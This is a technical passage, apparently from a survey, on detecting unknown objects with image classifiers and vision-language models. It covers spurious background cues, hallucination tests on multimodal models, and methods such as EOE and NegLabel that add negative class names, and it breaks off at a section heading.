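The unknown pictures with a familiar background were photographs of water and land without the birds. The unrelated pictures came from three common test collections, one of house numbers and two of scenes. The detector used the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four training runs, and the last column is the mean over the three unrelated collections.

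| Birds on their usual background | Bird-free water and land scenes accepted | Unrelated pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 90% | 74.39% | 51.32% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes both kinds of unknown picture harder to detect, and that pictures with a shared background are much harder to detect than the other kind.

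The first row complicates this, because the detector accepted about 60% of the bird-free scenes even when the background was useless for telling the birds apart. These scenes look like training pictures with the bird taken out, so the network may accept them because they are familiar, without having learned any link between water and waterbirds. The gap between the two columns also narrows from about 41 points to 23 as the correlation grows. The results for the bird-free scenes had a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points between runs, so a rise from 60% to 74% over four runs is fairly weak evidence.

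A simpler test gives clearer support. The known classes were the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and the unknown pictures showed other digits on the same colours. FPR95 was 5.4% when the colours were unrelated to the digits. It rose to 13.5% when 70% of each digit's pictures had one of its two usual colours, and to 30.5% when 90% did.

To check that the shared background was the cause, Ming and colleagues looked at which class the network chose for the bird-free scenes. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", where guessing would give about 50%. They found the same pattern in a collection of portraits where most grey-haired people were men. A network trained to recognise grey hair labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

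So the background largely determined which name a scene received. It may also have determined whether the scene passed the threshold, but this is less certain because a picture without a bird contains little else for the network to use. Comparing these shares at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 would have strengthened the case.

Ming and colleagues also prove that such errors can be arbitrarily confident. In their simplified model, a picture has object features and background features, and the unknown object gives no evidence for either class. The probability of class 1 is then

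$$P(y=1) = \sigma\left(2\beta b + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $b$ is the strength of the background in the direction the classifier relies on, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\eta$ is the share of class 1 in the training data. With two equally common classes the logarithm is zero, and a background strong enough to make $2\beta b$ equal 4.6 gives a confidence of 99%. The theorem shows that such pictures exist, not that they are common. It fits the empty snowfield that a system accepts as a polar bear. It does not fit the ox, whose horns are real evidence for "bighorn".

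One comparison applied five detection scores to the same networks. Two of the scores compare the network's internal features with those of the training classes. At a correlation of 0.7, these two cut FPR95 on the unrelated pictures from 47.53% with ordinary softmax scores to less than 1%. On the bird-free scenes, which have familiar backgrounds, they cut it only from 74.68% to 69.35% and 58.25%. A test with unrelated pictures alone would therefore have made both scores look nearly perfect, even though they still accepted most of the bird-free scenes.

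Changing the training helped little. Ming and colleagues tried five methods designed to stop a network from depending on an object's surroundings. The best of them on Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues developed to improve worst-group accuracy, lowered FPR95 on the bird-free scenes only from 74.22% to 70.79%, well within the variation between runs.

### Removing the right name from a VLM's list

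Researchers cannot set the correlation between backgrounds and names in a VLM already trained on web data, but they can change the list of possible answers. Miller and colleagues did this to test what happens when the closed-set assumption, that the right answer is always on the list, is false.

They ran each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures through a classifier twice. The first time, the list contained all 1,000 class names, and they kept the scores of the correct answers. The second time, they removed the picture's own class, so each of the 50,000 answers was an error. They then checked whether the classifier's confidence could separate the correct answers from the errors.

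They measured this with precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system accepts. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave 31,023 correct answers with the full list. At a threshold that kept 95% of them, precision was 46.2%, so the system also accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 errors. Raising the threshold until 95% of the accepted answers were correct kept only 3.4% of all the correct answers, or about 1,050.

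LanguageBind, the best of five other models that match pictures with text, did somewhat better, reaching 58.4% precision at 95% recall and 11.1% recall at 95% precision. These figures came from scoring each answer by how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the names rather than by its highest probability.

Precision depends heavily on how many unknown pictures a test contains, and this test has more of them than correct answers. If CLIP were shown one unlisted object for every ten pictures it named correctly, the threshold that gave 46.2% precision would give about 93%. The test is also strict because it removes one name but keeps those of the most similar classes, so a husky can still match "malamute" when "Siberian husky" is not on the list. Such errors can occur without a misleading background, and the test does not separate them from errors caused by one.

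Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name each one. They used 4,952 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. For each photograph, they removed the names of all its labelled objects from the list the detectors could choose from. The detectors still produced between 20 and 300 boxes per photograph on average, all of them wrong. Most of these boxes had low confidence, but so did many correct boxes. At 95% recall, precision was between 5.9% and 21.9%.

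The detector results also show that AUROC can be misleading. The detector ViLD had an AUROC of 97.0%, yet only 7.5% of the boxes it accepted at 95% recall were correct. It produced almost 1.5 million wrong boxes and about 16,000 correct ones, so even a small fraction of the wrong boxes outnumbered the correct ones. AUROC does not change with the number of errors, so Miller and colleagues avoid it as their main measure.

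### When extra names help

One possible remedy is to add wrong answers to the model's list and reject a picture as "unknown" if it matches one of them better than any real class. Miller and colleagues did this with random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl". The table shows the results with 2,500 strings.

| Model | Errors left, of 50,000 | Accuracy with the full list, before and after | Precision at 95% recall, before and after |
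|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35,092 | 62.1%, 57.3% | 46.2%, 49.8% |
| ALIGN | 37,738 | 65.2%, 61.2% | 48.1%, 49.5% |
| CoCa | 34,360 | 63.4%, 58.2% | 46.0%, 50.9% |
| SigLIP | 26,110 | 75.7%, 69.0% | 52.1%, 60.2% |
| ImageBind | 22,872 | 76.8%, 68.4% | 52.8%, 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 21,230 | 78.5%, 69.1% | 54.7%, 68.2% |

The strings caught a quarter to three fifths of the errors but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points. ImageBind and LanguageBind gained most. CLIP and ALIGN gained little, because the strings mainly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway. At a required precision of 95%, the strings cut CLIP's recall from 3.4% to 1.6%.

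The softmax formula helps to explain why meaningless strings can work at all. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of the exponentials for the real names and $N(x)$ the sum for the added strings. The probability of a real class $y$ becomes

$$p'(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z(x)+N(x)}$$

The strings therefore help if they take a larger share of the probability from unknown pictures than from known ones. With the invented similarities from the bighorn example, if every string has a similarity of 0.20 to every picture, adding 2,500 strings lowers the probability of "bighorn" from 95% to 53% for the real bighorn, but from 94% to 2% for the ox. The ox loses more because it matched all the real names less well, and the strings give softmax a fixed level to compare those matches with. This restores some of the information about absolute similarity that softmax otherwise discards.

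If this explanation is right, strings should help most when raw similarity already identifies unknowns well. The results fit this prediction. Raw similarity alone gave an AUROC of 79.2% for ImageBind and 81.6% for LanguageBind, but only about 72% for CLIP and ALIGN. On this account, the strings penalise any picture that matches the whole list poorly, rather than targeting specific features such as horns or backgrounds.

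Miller and colleagues also added random vectors without using the text encoder, drawing them to match the mean and spread of the vectors of the real names. With 2,500 vectors, CoCa and LanguageBind hardly changed, and ImageBind improved moderately. SigLIP's precision at 95% recall rose from 52.1% to 83.9%, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%.

The object detectors were just as inconsistent. Adding 100 random vectors removed about three quarters of OV-DETR's wrong boxes and barely affected its performance on listed objects. With 100 random strings, ViLD became worse at telling correct boxes from wrong ones. The most extreme case was Detic, another detector. With 100 random vectors, it produced no wrong boxes, but its correct boxes fell from 14,670 to 371. It still scored 100% on all the precision and recall measures, because it had no wrong boxes and recall here counts only the correct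 answers that remain.

Adding real words had the opposite effect. Miller and colleagues added names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, choosing ones related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. As the list grew, accuracy fell and it became harder to tell correct answers from errors. They conclude that listing every noun may not be a feasible way to avoid unknown objects.

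The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The added WordNet names seem to have counted as ordinary classes, so a picture that matched one of them counted as an error, whereas a match with a random string counted as a rejection. The added names were also wrong for every picture in the test. The experiment therefore measures the harm from extra names but not their main benefit, which is that one of them might be the right name for the unknown object. For this reason, later systems choose the added names deliberately.

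### Asking whether an object is present

Many current systems are multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words rather than comparing vectors with a list. For a question such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", the model has one class to consider and can reject it by answering "no". In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether cues in the rest of the picture change the answer.

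SpurLens looks for the cues automatically. For each class, GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear with it. The pipeline queries GPT-4 again to filter out parts of the object itself, such as the screen of a laptop, and things that are hard to locate, such as sunlight. The object detector OWLv2 then searches every picture for each remaining cue, and the pipeline ranks the pictures by the detector's confidence that the cue is there.

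The pipeline puts the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking to the model, with three wordings of the question. For pictures that contain the object, the effect of the cue is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object and cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object without cue})$$

SpurLens measures a second gap on pictures without the object, where every "yes" is a false report. It calculates this gap for each proposed cue and keeps the cue with the largest one. When SpurLens tested LLaVA on birds, a feeder caused the most false reports.

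Each cell in the table gives two averages over the classes, the first for pictures with the strongest cue and the second for pictures without it. The ImageNet averages cover 100 of its classes.

| Model | Objects recognised, COCO | False reports, COCO | False reports, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3%, 80.1% | 13.5%, 1.8% | 12.1%, 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9%, 86.4% | 6.8%, 0.3% | 18.8%, 1.9% |
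| Llama-3.2 | 95.0%, 80.0% | 18.1%, 3.8% | 9.0%, 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6%, 79.6% | 21.8%, 2.7% | 18.4%, 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0%, 67.6% | 11.2%, 1.4% | 5.2%, 0.2% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and falsely reported more objects when it was present. The newest model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026, made fewer false reports than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but more on ImageNet, so newer models do not consistently make fewer false reports. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because SpurLens may choose a different cue for each model. None of the five is among the strongest models of 2026.

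### How much of the effect is due to the cue

Picking the largest of many gaps gives a sizeable gap even if no cue matters. Hosseini and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by ranking the pictures at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap in recognition. On COCO, random rankings gave average gaps of 8.4 to 10.6 points for the four models they checked, compared with 14.8 to 20.4 for SpurLens, so roughly half of the measured drop could come from selection alone. For Qwen2-VL on ImageNet, the SpurLens gap of 6.7 points was only slightly larger than the random gap of 5.0.

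The increase in false reports is harder to explain this way. When Hosseini and colleagues chose COCO pictures from the same broad category as the missing object, without regard to any cue, Qwen2-VL falsely reported the object in 3.1% of them. The rate was 13.5% when the picture contained the strongest cue. They also used Spurious ImageNet, an existing collection of pictures that contain a cue but not the object. Qwen2-VL made false reports in 9.5% of these pictures and 1.1% of randomly chosen ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 3.2% and 0.3%.

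Some of the reports counted as false may be correct. A photograph of a feeder could contain a small bird that nobody labelled, and pictures with a strong cue are the most likely to contain such an object. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this part of the COCO test because so many of them were unlabelled. The problem could be worse on ImageNet, where each picture has only one label.

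To make sure the object was absent, they removed the parts of each picture that showed it before the model's image encoder processed them. On a set of ImageNet classes with strong cues, Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 50.2% of pictures with many of the usual cues and 37.2% of pictures with few. The difference is evidence that the cues have an effect. But both rates are far higher than for ordinary photographs, perhaps because a picture with a piece missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, or because the shape of the gap reveals the object.

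Hosseini and colleagues also used Waterbirds. They defined "waterbird" in the prompt with a list of species and asked whether the picture contained one. Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" for 36% of landbirds shown on water and 4% of those shown on land. For Llama-3.2, the figures were 61% and 29%. The water background therefore raised the error rate by 32 percentage points in both models. The effect may be smaller for other class names, because the word "waterbird" itself mentions water.

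Changing the prompt reduced Qwen2-VL's false reports but also made it miss more real objects. When Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture before answering, Qwen2-VL's false reports in pictures with a cue fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, and the share of real objects it recognised without their usual cue fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. Warning it about the strongest cue for each class lowered these figures to 4.8% and 88.9%. These changes look more like a stricter threshold for answering "yes" than a weaker dependence on the cue, because the model answered "no" more often whether or not the object was there.

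The image encoder probably contributes to the problem along with the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder alone and found about the same average recognition gap as in the full model. The two gaps were only loosely related from class to class (correlation 0.25), so the encoder does not seem to fully determine which classes are affected.

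### Naming objects without a list

A multimodal language model can also name an object freely, without a list of classes. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (ICCV 2025), Conti, Mancini and colleagues asked 13 such models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten collections of pictures. Free naming avoids the errors caused by a short list, because a model that sees an ox can answer "ox". Models can still confuse similar classes or be influenced by the surroundings, and they can also give answers that are correct but too general, such as "dog" for a pug. For everyday objects and places, the best model's answer contained the exact label for 46.4% of pictures, compared with 76.4% for CLIP with the list of classes. For flowers, food and pets, the figures were 35.7% and 85.0%. Exact matching counts "sofa" as wrong for "couch", and a more lenient check by a language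 model accepted up to 78.7% of answers for everyday objects and places. Conti and colleagues also found that between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers matched something else that an automatic tagging tool found in the picture, so the models were often naming a different object or part of the scene. A system that has to reject unknown objects would still need a rule for deciding whether a free answer such as "sheep" counts as "bighorn".

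## Adding names of simulated classes to the list

Before VLMs, researchers simulated unknown classes by generating extra samples for a classifier to train on. Neal and colleagues (2018) generated "counterfactual" images, which resemble the training pictures but belong to no known class, and trained the classifier to put them in one additional class. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists an AUROC of 69.9% for this method on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, compared with 69.5% for an earlier method that generated nothing. DIAS (2022) simulates unknowns at several levels of difficulty. Other methods, surveyed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), generate feature vectors instead of pictures, taking them from regions where known pictures are rare. All these methods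 train a classifier on pictures of the known classes, whereas with a VLM a simulated class can be added by name alone.

### Why an added name helps

Simulated classes dilute the closed-set score in the same way as the random strings that Miller and colleagues added. If $Z_c$ and $Z_v$ are the summed exponentials of the closed-set and simulated classes, a score of $S$ falls to

$$S' = S\cdot\frac{Z_c}{Z_c+Z_v}$$

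Well-chosen names make $Z_v/Z_c$ much larger for unknown pictures than for known ones.

Suppose the list is bighorn, tabby cat and hog, and we add gazelle and buffalo. The table gives invented logits, which are similarities divided by the temperature.

| Picture | Bighorn | Tabby cat | Hog | Gazelle | Buffalo | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ox | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
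| Bighorn | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

For the ox, $Z_c$ is about 176 and $Z_v$ about 393, so the score falls to 31% of its old value. For the bighorn, the sums are about 1,124 and 238, and the score keeps 83% of its value. The gap between the two pictures' scores grows from 0.13 to 0.54, even though "ox" is still not on the list.

Adding an unrelated name barely changes the scores. If "bookcase" is the only addition and has a logit of 1 for both pictures, the scores become 0.83 and 0.97.

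Adding a name that is too close to a known class does harm. Suppose we also add "mountain sheep", with a logit of 7 for the bighorn and 5 for the ox. The scores fall to 0.45 and 0.21, and the gap shrinks to 0.24, so most of the gain is lost. The bighorn still outscores the ox, but the same threshold applies to the whole list. If cats and hogs still score about 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 accepts them but rejects the bighorn, and a threshold low enough to accept the bighorn also accepts more unknown pictures.

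Adding similar names can also lower the scores of known animals in unusual places. Suppose a polar bear on grass has a logit of only 5 for "polar bear" because the snow is missing, and the other two names on the list have logits of 2 and 3. Its score is 0.84. If we add "brown bear" with a logit of 5.5, the score drops to 0.35. The names that best catch unknown lookalikes can therefore make the system more likely to reject a known animal when its usual cues are absent.

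Negating the known names is a poor way to get new ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) added "the opposite of" in front of each known name and used these phrases as the unknown classes. AUROC was 71.9% with CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown set, and 61.4% with the two swapped. "The opposite of horse" still contains the word "horse", so CLIP probably treats it much like a synonym.

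### Captioning each test picture

ZOC, the system that Esmaeilpour and colleagues built, makes a new list of names for every test picture. They trained a text generator on top of CLIP's image encoder, using captioned photographs from COCO. For a test picture, ZOC then works as follows:

1. The generator produces a description word by word. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words, because it needs a varied set of candidates and not one good sentence.
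2. ZOC adds all these words to the known names and puts each one into the prompt "This is a photo of a".
3. CLIP's softmax divides the probability among the combined list. The total share of the generated words, $Z_v/(Z_c+Z_v)$, is the score for "unknown".

With the names in the invented example, this score would be 0.69 for the ox and 0.17 for the bighorn.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC by splitting the classes of datasets of small images into known and unknown. Its AUROC averaged 91.0% over five tests, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's ordinary softmax score. When the known classes were vehicles and the unknown ones animals, which are easy to tell apart, ZOC reached 97.8% and softmax 94.9%. With 20 classes from CIFAR-100 known and the other 80 unknown, ZOC reached 82.1% and softmax 78.1%.

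The ZOC paper says that ZOC beats all the other methods by a large margin, but this isn't true of every test. A classifier initialized with CLIP's weights and trained on pictures of the known classes reached 83.5% on CIFAR-100 and matched ZOC's 84.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ZOC's results are still good, because it used no such pictures for training.

ZOC can reject a picture of an unknown class without generating the right name. It rejected a picture of a boat without generating "boat", because other generated words fitted the picture better than the known names did. But the generator also produces fitting words for known pictures. For a picture of an espresso, a known class, it produced "coffee", and ZOC wrongly gave the picture a high score for "unknown". This is the "mountain sheep" problem, and it is hard to avoid with captioning because the generator's task is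 to describe whatever is in the picture. ZOC also made errors in the other direction. It accepted a picture of guacamole because "frying pan" was on the list, and gave tractors low scores for "unknown" because they resembled school buses and go-karts.

ZOC does badly when the list of known classes is long. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes and pictures from four other collections as the unknowns. ZOC's average FPR95 was 85.19%, compared with 43.93% for softmax over the known names alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that the generator fails to produce effective names when there are many known classes. Another likely reason is that everyday caption words such as "dog" and "bird" describe hundreds of the known ImageNet classes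 and take probability away from them.

### Asking a language model for similar classes

A fixed list avoids having to caption every picture. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained such a list from GPT-3.5, which saw only the known names. LMC also gets its names from a language model, but through a longer sequence of questions. Cao and colleagues call their system EOE and use a different prompt for each kind of test:

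- For far unknowns, which have little in common with the known classes, the model sorts the known names into broad categories. It then lists classes that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them.
- For near unknowns, such as a zebra when "horse" is known, the model names three visually similar classes for each known class. The prompt asks for classes from "broader and different domains", which should keep out synonyms.
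- For fine-grained tests, in which all classes are of one type, such as birds, the model lists 500 others of that type.

EOE removes simulated names that exactly match the name of a known class. In one of the near tests, Cao and colleagues also removed names whose cosine similarity to a known name was above 0.85, because otherwise the system would have rejected too many pictures of known classes.

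Choosing the prompt requires knowing what kind of unknown picture to expect, which a working system often can't know. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this but report that EOE still beat ordinary softmax in most cases when they always used the prompt for far unknowns.

EOE's score subtracts part of the best match among the added names from the best match among the known ones:

$$S_{\text{EOE}} = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{known}} p_i \;-\; \beta\max_{k\,\in\,\text{added}} p_k, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

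EOE uses the subtraction because its softmax has a temperature of 1. At that temperature, similarities of 0.28 and 0.20 become exponentials of 1.32 and 1.22, so a good match counts for only 8% more than a poor one. Adding names to the denominator therefore lowers every picture's score by nearly the same factor. In one setting on ImageNet, adding names without the subtraction reduced average FPR95 only from 42.77% to 40.81%. With the subtraction, it fell to 33.36%. The larger denominator alone thus explains little of EOE's improvement.

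The table shows FPR95 for several tests. "Raw similarity" is the highest similarity to any known name, without softmax. For the last column, Cao and colleagues added the real names of the unknown classes, which would not be available in practice. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of ImageNet classes chosen to resemble each other.

| Known and unknown pictures | Softmax, known names only | Raw similarity, known names only | EOE | With the true unknown names |
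|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, scenes (far) | 44.71% | 63.67% | 30.16% | 13.24% |
| ImageNet, textures (far) | 57.85% | 86.61% | 57.53% | 24.29% |
| ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 (near) | 5.00% | 9.70% | 4.20% | 0.20% |
| ImageNet-20, ImageNet-10 (near) | 17.40% | 14.00% | 13.93% | 0.20% |
| Birds, other birds | 83.58% | 76.89% | 74.74% | 61.23% |
| Cars, other cars | 83.99% | 72.18% | 76.83% | 58.31% |
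| Food, other food | 43.38% | 41.73% | 37.95% | 11.34% |
| Pets, other pets | 63.92% | 65.66% | 52.55% | 29.17% |

EOE beat softmax in every row, but only slightly on textures. Its added names are mostly objects, so a close-up of a striped or bubbly surface may match none of them.

On the four fine-grained tests, EOE and raw similarity had nearly the same average AUROC (81.82% and 81.77%), but EOE had a better average FPR95 (60.52% compared with 64.11%). Much of the benefit of the 500 added names on these tests may therefore come from restoring the absolute similarity that softmax discards, which random strings also seem to restore. This does not explain the results on scenes, where raw similarity was much worse than softmax and EOE was better than both.

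The last column suggests how much the results could improve with better names. In the near tests, the true names almost eliminated the errors. But for birds, CLIP still accepted 61% of the unknown pictures even when the list included the right name for each. Adding names can't help much if CLIP can't distinguish two species.

Cao and colleagues stress that EOE works even when the language model doesn't name the actual unknown classes. When the known set was ImageNet-10, the model suggested "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives matched that name better than any known one. When the known and unknown sets were swapped, pictures of antelopes matched "giraffe" in the same way. Asking the model for irrelevant or visually dissimilar classes gave worse results on ImageNet-10 than asking for similar ones. The choice of language model mattered less, though lists from LLaMA2-7B and Claude 2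 gave a lower FPR95 than the one from GPT-3.5.

These results fit the idea that added names compete for shared features such as a long metal body. But no test varied such a feature on its own, so the names could also work through overall resemblance.

### Pruning a large vocabulary

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, started with 11,508 ordinary nouns and reduced them to a small set of vectors. Their method does this in three steps:

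1. It groups the vectors of the nouns into 500 clusters and represents each cluster by its mean, which they call a prototype.
2. It keeps only the 50 prototypes furthest from the known names, which removes most synonyms.
3. It creates 150 further vectors between the known and unknown regions. For this it picks 150 known names at the edges of their own clusters and mixes each one's vector $e$ with that of the nearest prototype, $o$.

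The mixture is

$$\tilde{o} = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha e$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so each new vector lies closer to the prototype than to the known name. The mixed vectors do not correspond to any actual word. They are meant to catch unknown pictures that the remote prototypes would miss.

Ding and Pang added the resulting 200 vectors to CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder trained to represent what a picture does not show. The table gives the average FPR95 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known set and four collections of far unknowns.

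| Vectors added to CLIPN | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.10% |
| All the nouns | 35.60% |
| Clustering only | 31.45% |
| Removal of close vectors only | 32.73% |
| Clustering and removal | 26.51% |
| Clustering, removal and mixed vectors | 24.12% |

Adding all the nouns made detection worse than adding none. Ding and Pang blame near-synonyms of known classes and the large number of added names, which together take too much probability from known pictures. Clustering and removal improved on CLIPN only when combined.

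The gains were smaller for near unknowns. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown set, FPR95 fell from 21.92% to 16.94%, and with the sets reversed it fell from 55.24% to 50.67%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from unknown classes that an ImageNet classifier misclassifies with high confidence, it fell only from 54.30% to 52.55%. Raw similarity with no added names did about as well there, at 52.35%.

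### Successors that use names alone

Several later systems build on NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. NegLabel takes thousands of WordNet entries and keeps those least similar to the known names, whereas EOE looks for names that resemble the known classes. Dissimilar names rarely take probability from pictures of known classes, and with thousands of them, one is likely to fit an unknown picture from a quite different field. NegLabel scores a picture by the known names' share of the total, $Z_c/(Z_c+Z_v)$, which it calculates for separate groups of added names and then averages.

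Filtering names by vector distance does not remove every harmful one. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) traced the wrongful rejection of pictures of known classes to added names that were proper nouns or subcategories of those classes. For example, if "hog" is a known class, the name of a hog breed would compete with it. *NegRefine* filters out both kinds of name and changes the score for pictures that match several names at once. In object detection, *NegAS* (2026) asks a language model for candidate names and likewise discards those too similar to a known class, such as "sofa" if "couch" is a known class.

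Peng and colleagues try to correct for harmful names statistically. They assume that a share $\tau$ of the vocabulary really belongs with the known classes. Let $A$ be the average exponential over the vocabulary and $B$ the average over the words that belong with the known classes. The average over the remaining words is then $(A-\tau B)/(1-\tau)$, and the score with $m$ added words becomes

$$S = \frac{Z_c}{Z_c + m\,\dfrac{A-\tau B}{1-\tau}}$$

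Nobody knows which words make up $B$, so Peng and colleagues estimate it by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the $K$ known names. They set $\tau$ to 0.5.

The correction probably matters less than it appears to. With so little noise, $B$ is almost exactly $Z_c/K$. Substituting this into the formula makes the score depend on the picture only through the ratio $A/Z_c$, as it does without the correction. Both scores then rank the pictures in the same order and give the same AUROC and FPR95. Averaging over groups of words can change the order somewhat. But Peng and colleagues also choose their words differently, taking 12,000 that have many close neighbours in the vocabulary instead of those furthest from the known names. This choice may explain more of the improvement over NegLabel than the correction does.

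The next table compares the systems on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the same four collections of far unknowns. All used a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| System | Source of the added names | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | none | 43.93% | 90.82% |
| ZOC | captions of the test picture | 85.19% | 81.79% |
| EOE | language model | 30.09% | 92.96% |
| NegLabel | WordNet | 25.40% | 94.21% |
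| Ding and Pang | clustered nouns, added to CLIPN | 24.12% | 94.51% |
| Peng and colleagues | WordNet | 22.37% | 94.52% |

Peng and colleagues have the best figures here, but their lead in AUROC is tiny. They did not compare their system with NegRefine or CSP, another successor of NegLabel, so it is unclear which names-only system is strongest.

They did test whether added names still help when the known pictures are unusual, taking those pictures from ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that an ordinary ImageNet classifier gets wrong. FPR95 was 80.88% for softmax alone, 43.23% for NegLabel and 38.74% for their system. This is somewhat reassuring for cases like the polar bear on grass. But the unknown pictures were again very different from the known classes, and the added names were general vocabulary. A list of similar animals could have a different effect.

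### A harder test with near unknowns

Most of the unknowns in these comparisons are far unknowns, although an ox mistaken for a bighorn is a near one. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They began with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each picture using a language model's description, reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined when they disagreed. They kept 655 pictures of objects that they could name and that belonged to no ImageNet class. One shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

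On these pictures, the best supervised classifier had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested VLMs with added names, including the methods of NegLabel and EOE, but no combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. The pictures are unusually difficult, because people had mistaken each of them for a known class. Still, the result shows that an FPR95 of 22% on far unknowns is a poor guide to the FPR95 on near ones.

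### When an added name matches a test class

The vocabulary may include the classes that a test uses as unknowns. The test would then overstate how well the system handles objects that no added name describes. *CLIPScope* (2024), which selects around 10,000 names from a large vocabulary, defends such overlap as a sign that the selection works, since the selection does not use the test data. This defence is reasonable for a general vocabulary, which would also name many of the unknown objects that a system encounters in use. But it does not show how well the system handles unknown objects missing from the vocabulary.

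Peng and colleagues provide indirect evidence by changing the vocabulary. The table shows FPR95 for the iNaturalist pictures, all of which are plants in this test, and the average FPR95 over all four collections.

| Vocabulary | NegLabel, plants | NegLabel, average | Peng and colleagues, plants | Peng and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added names | 32.20% | 43.93% | 32.20% | 43.93% |
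| WordNet | 1.91% | 25.40% | 1.78% | 22.37% |
| 70,000 words sampled from a dictionary-like list | 3.25% | 30.59% | 2.16% | 26.92% |
| Common English words | 65.43% | 48.06% | 54.94% | 42.78% |

With common words added, both systems accepted far more plants than softmax did without any added names. The vocabulary probably contains few plant names, so adding its words mostly lowers the probability that known pictures get for known classes. But for one collection of scenes, common words cut NegLabel's FPR95 from 38.80% to 24.22%, presumably because kitchens and beaches have everyday names. The near-perfect results on plants therefore seem to depend on a vocabulary that covers plants.

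The added names may only need to cover the general area of the unknown classes, without matching them exactly. Ding and Pang removed every noun that matched a class in any of their test collections. They still accepted only 0.89% of the plants when they used the class names of ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, compared with 7.61% when they used ordinary nouns. They did not report results with the matching names left in, so their experiment doesn't show how much exact matches would help. EOE's results with the true names suggest that exact matches could help a lot, particularly for near unknowns.

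## How LMC combines simulated classes with generated reference images

ZOC, EOE and NegLabel represent each added class only by words. LMC (Large Model Collaboration) also generates images of every class, known or simulated, and compares the test image with them. It needs only the names of the known classes, with no training and no photographs.

Qu and colleagues built LMC from four existing models, reasoning that models trained in different ways contain different knowledge.

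| Model | Version | Task in LMC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5-turbo | Names simulated classes and describes scenes |
| DALL-E, an image generator | not specified | Draws the reference images |
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | Checks the reference images and compares the test picture with class names |
| DINO, an image encoder trained without text | DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | Compares the test picture with the reference images |

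*Prompt, Generate, then Cache* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had already used a similar combination of models, GPT-3, DALL-E, CLIP and DINO, in CaFo, a classifier that learns from a few labelled pictures per class. DALL-E draws extra training pictures from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CaFo keeps the ones that CLIP rates best and trains a small additional network on them. But CaFo always picks a class from its list, whereas LMC adds simulated classes so that it can reject pictures of unknown classes. LMC also prompts for varied scenes, has unsuitable pictures redrawn and does not train an additional network.

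### Three questions about the ladybug

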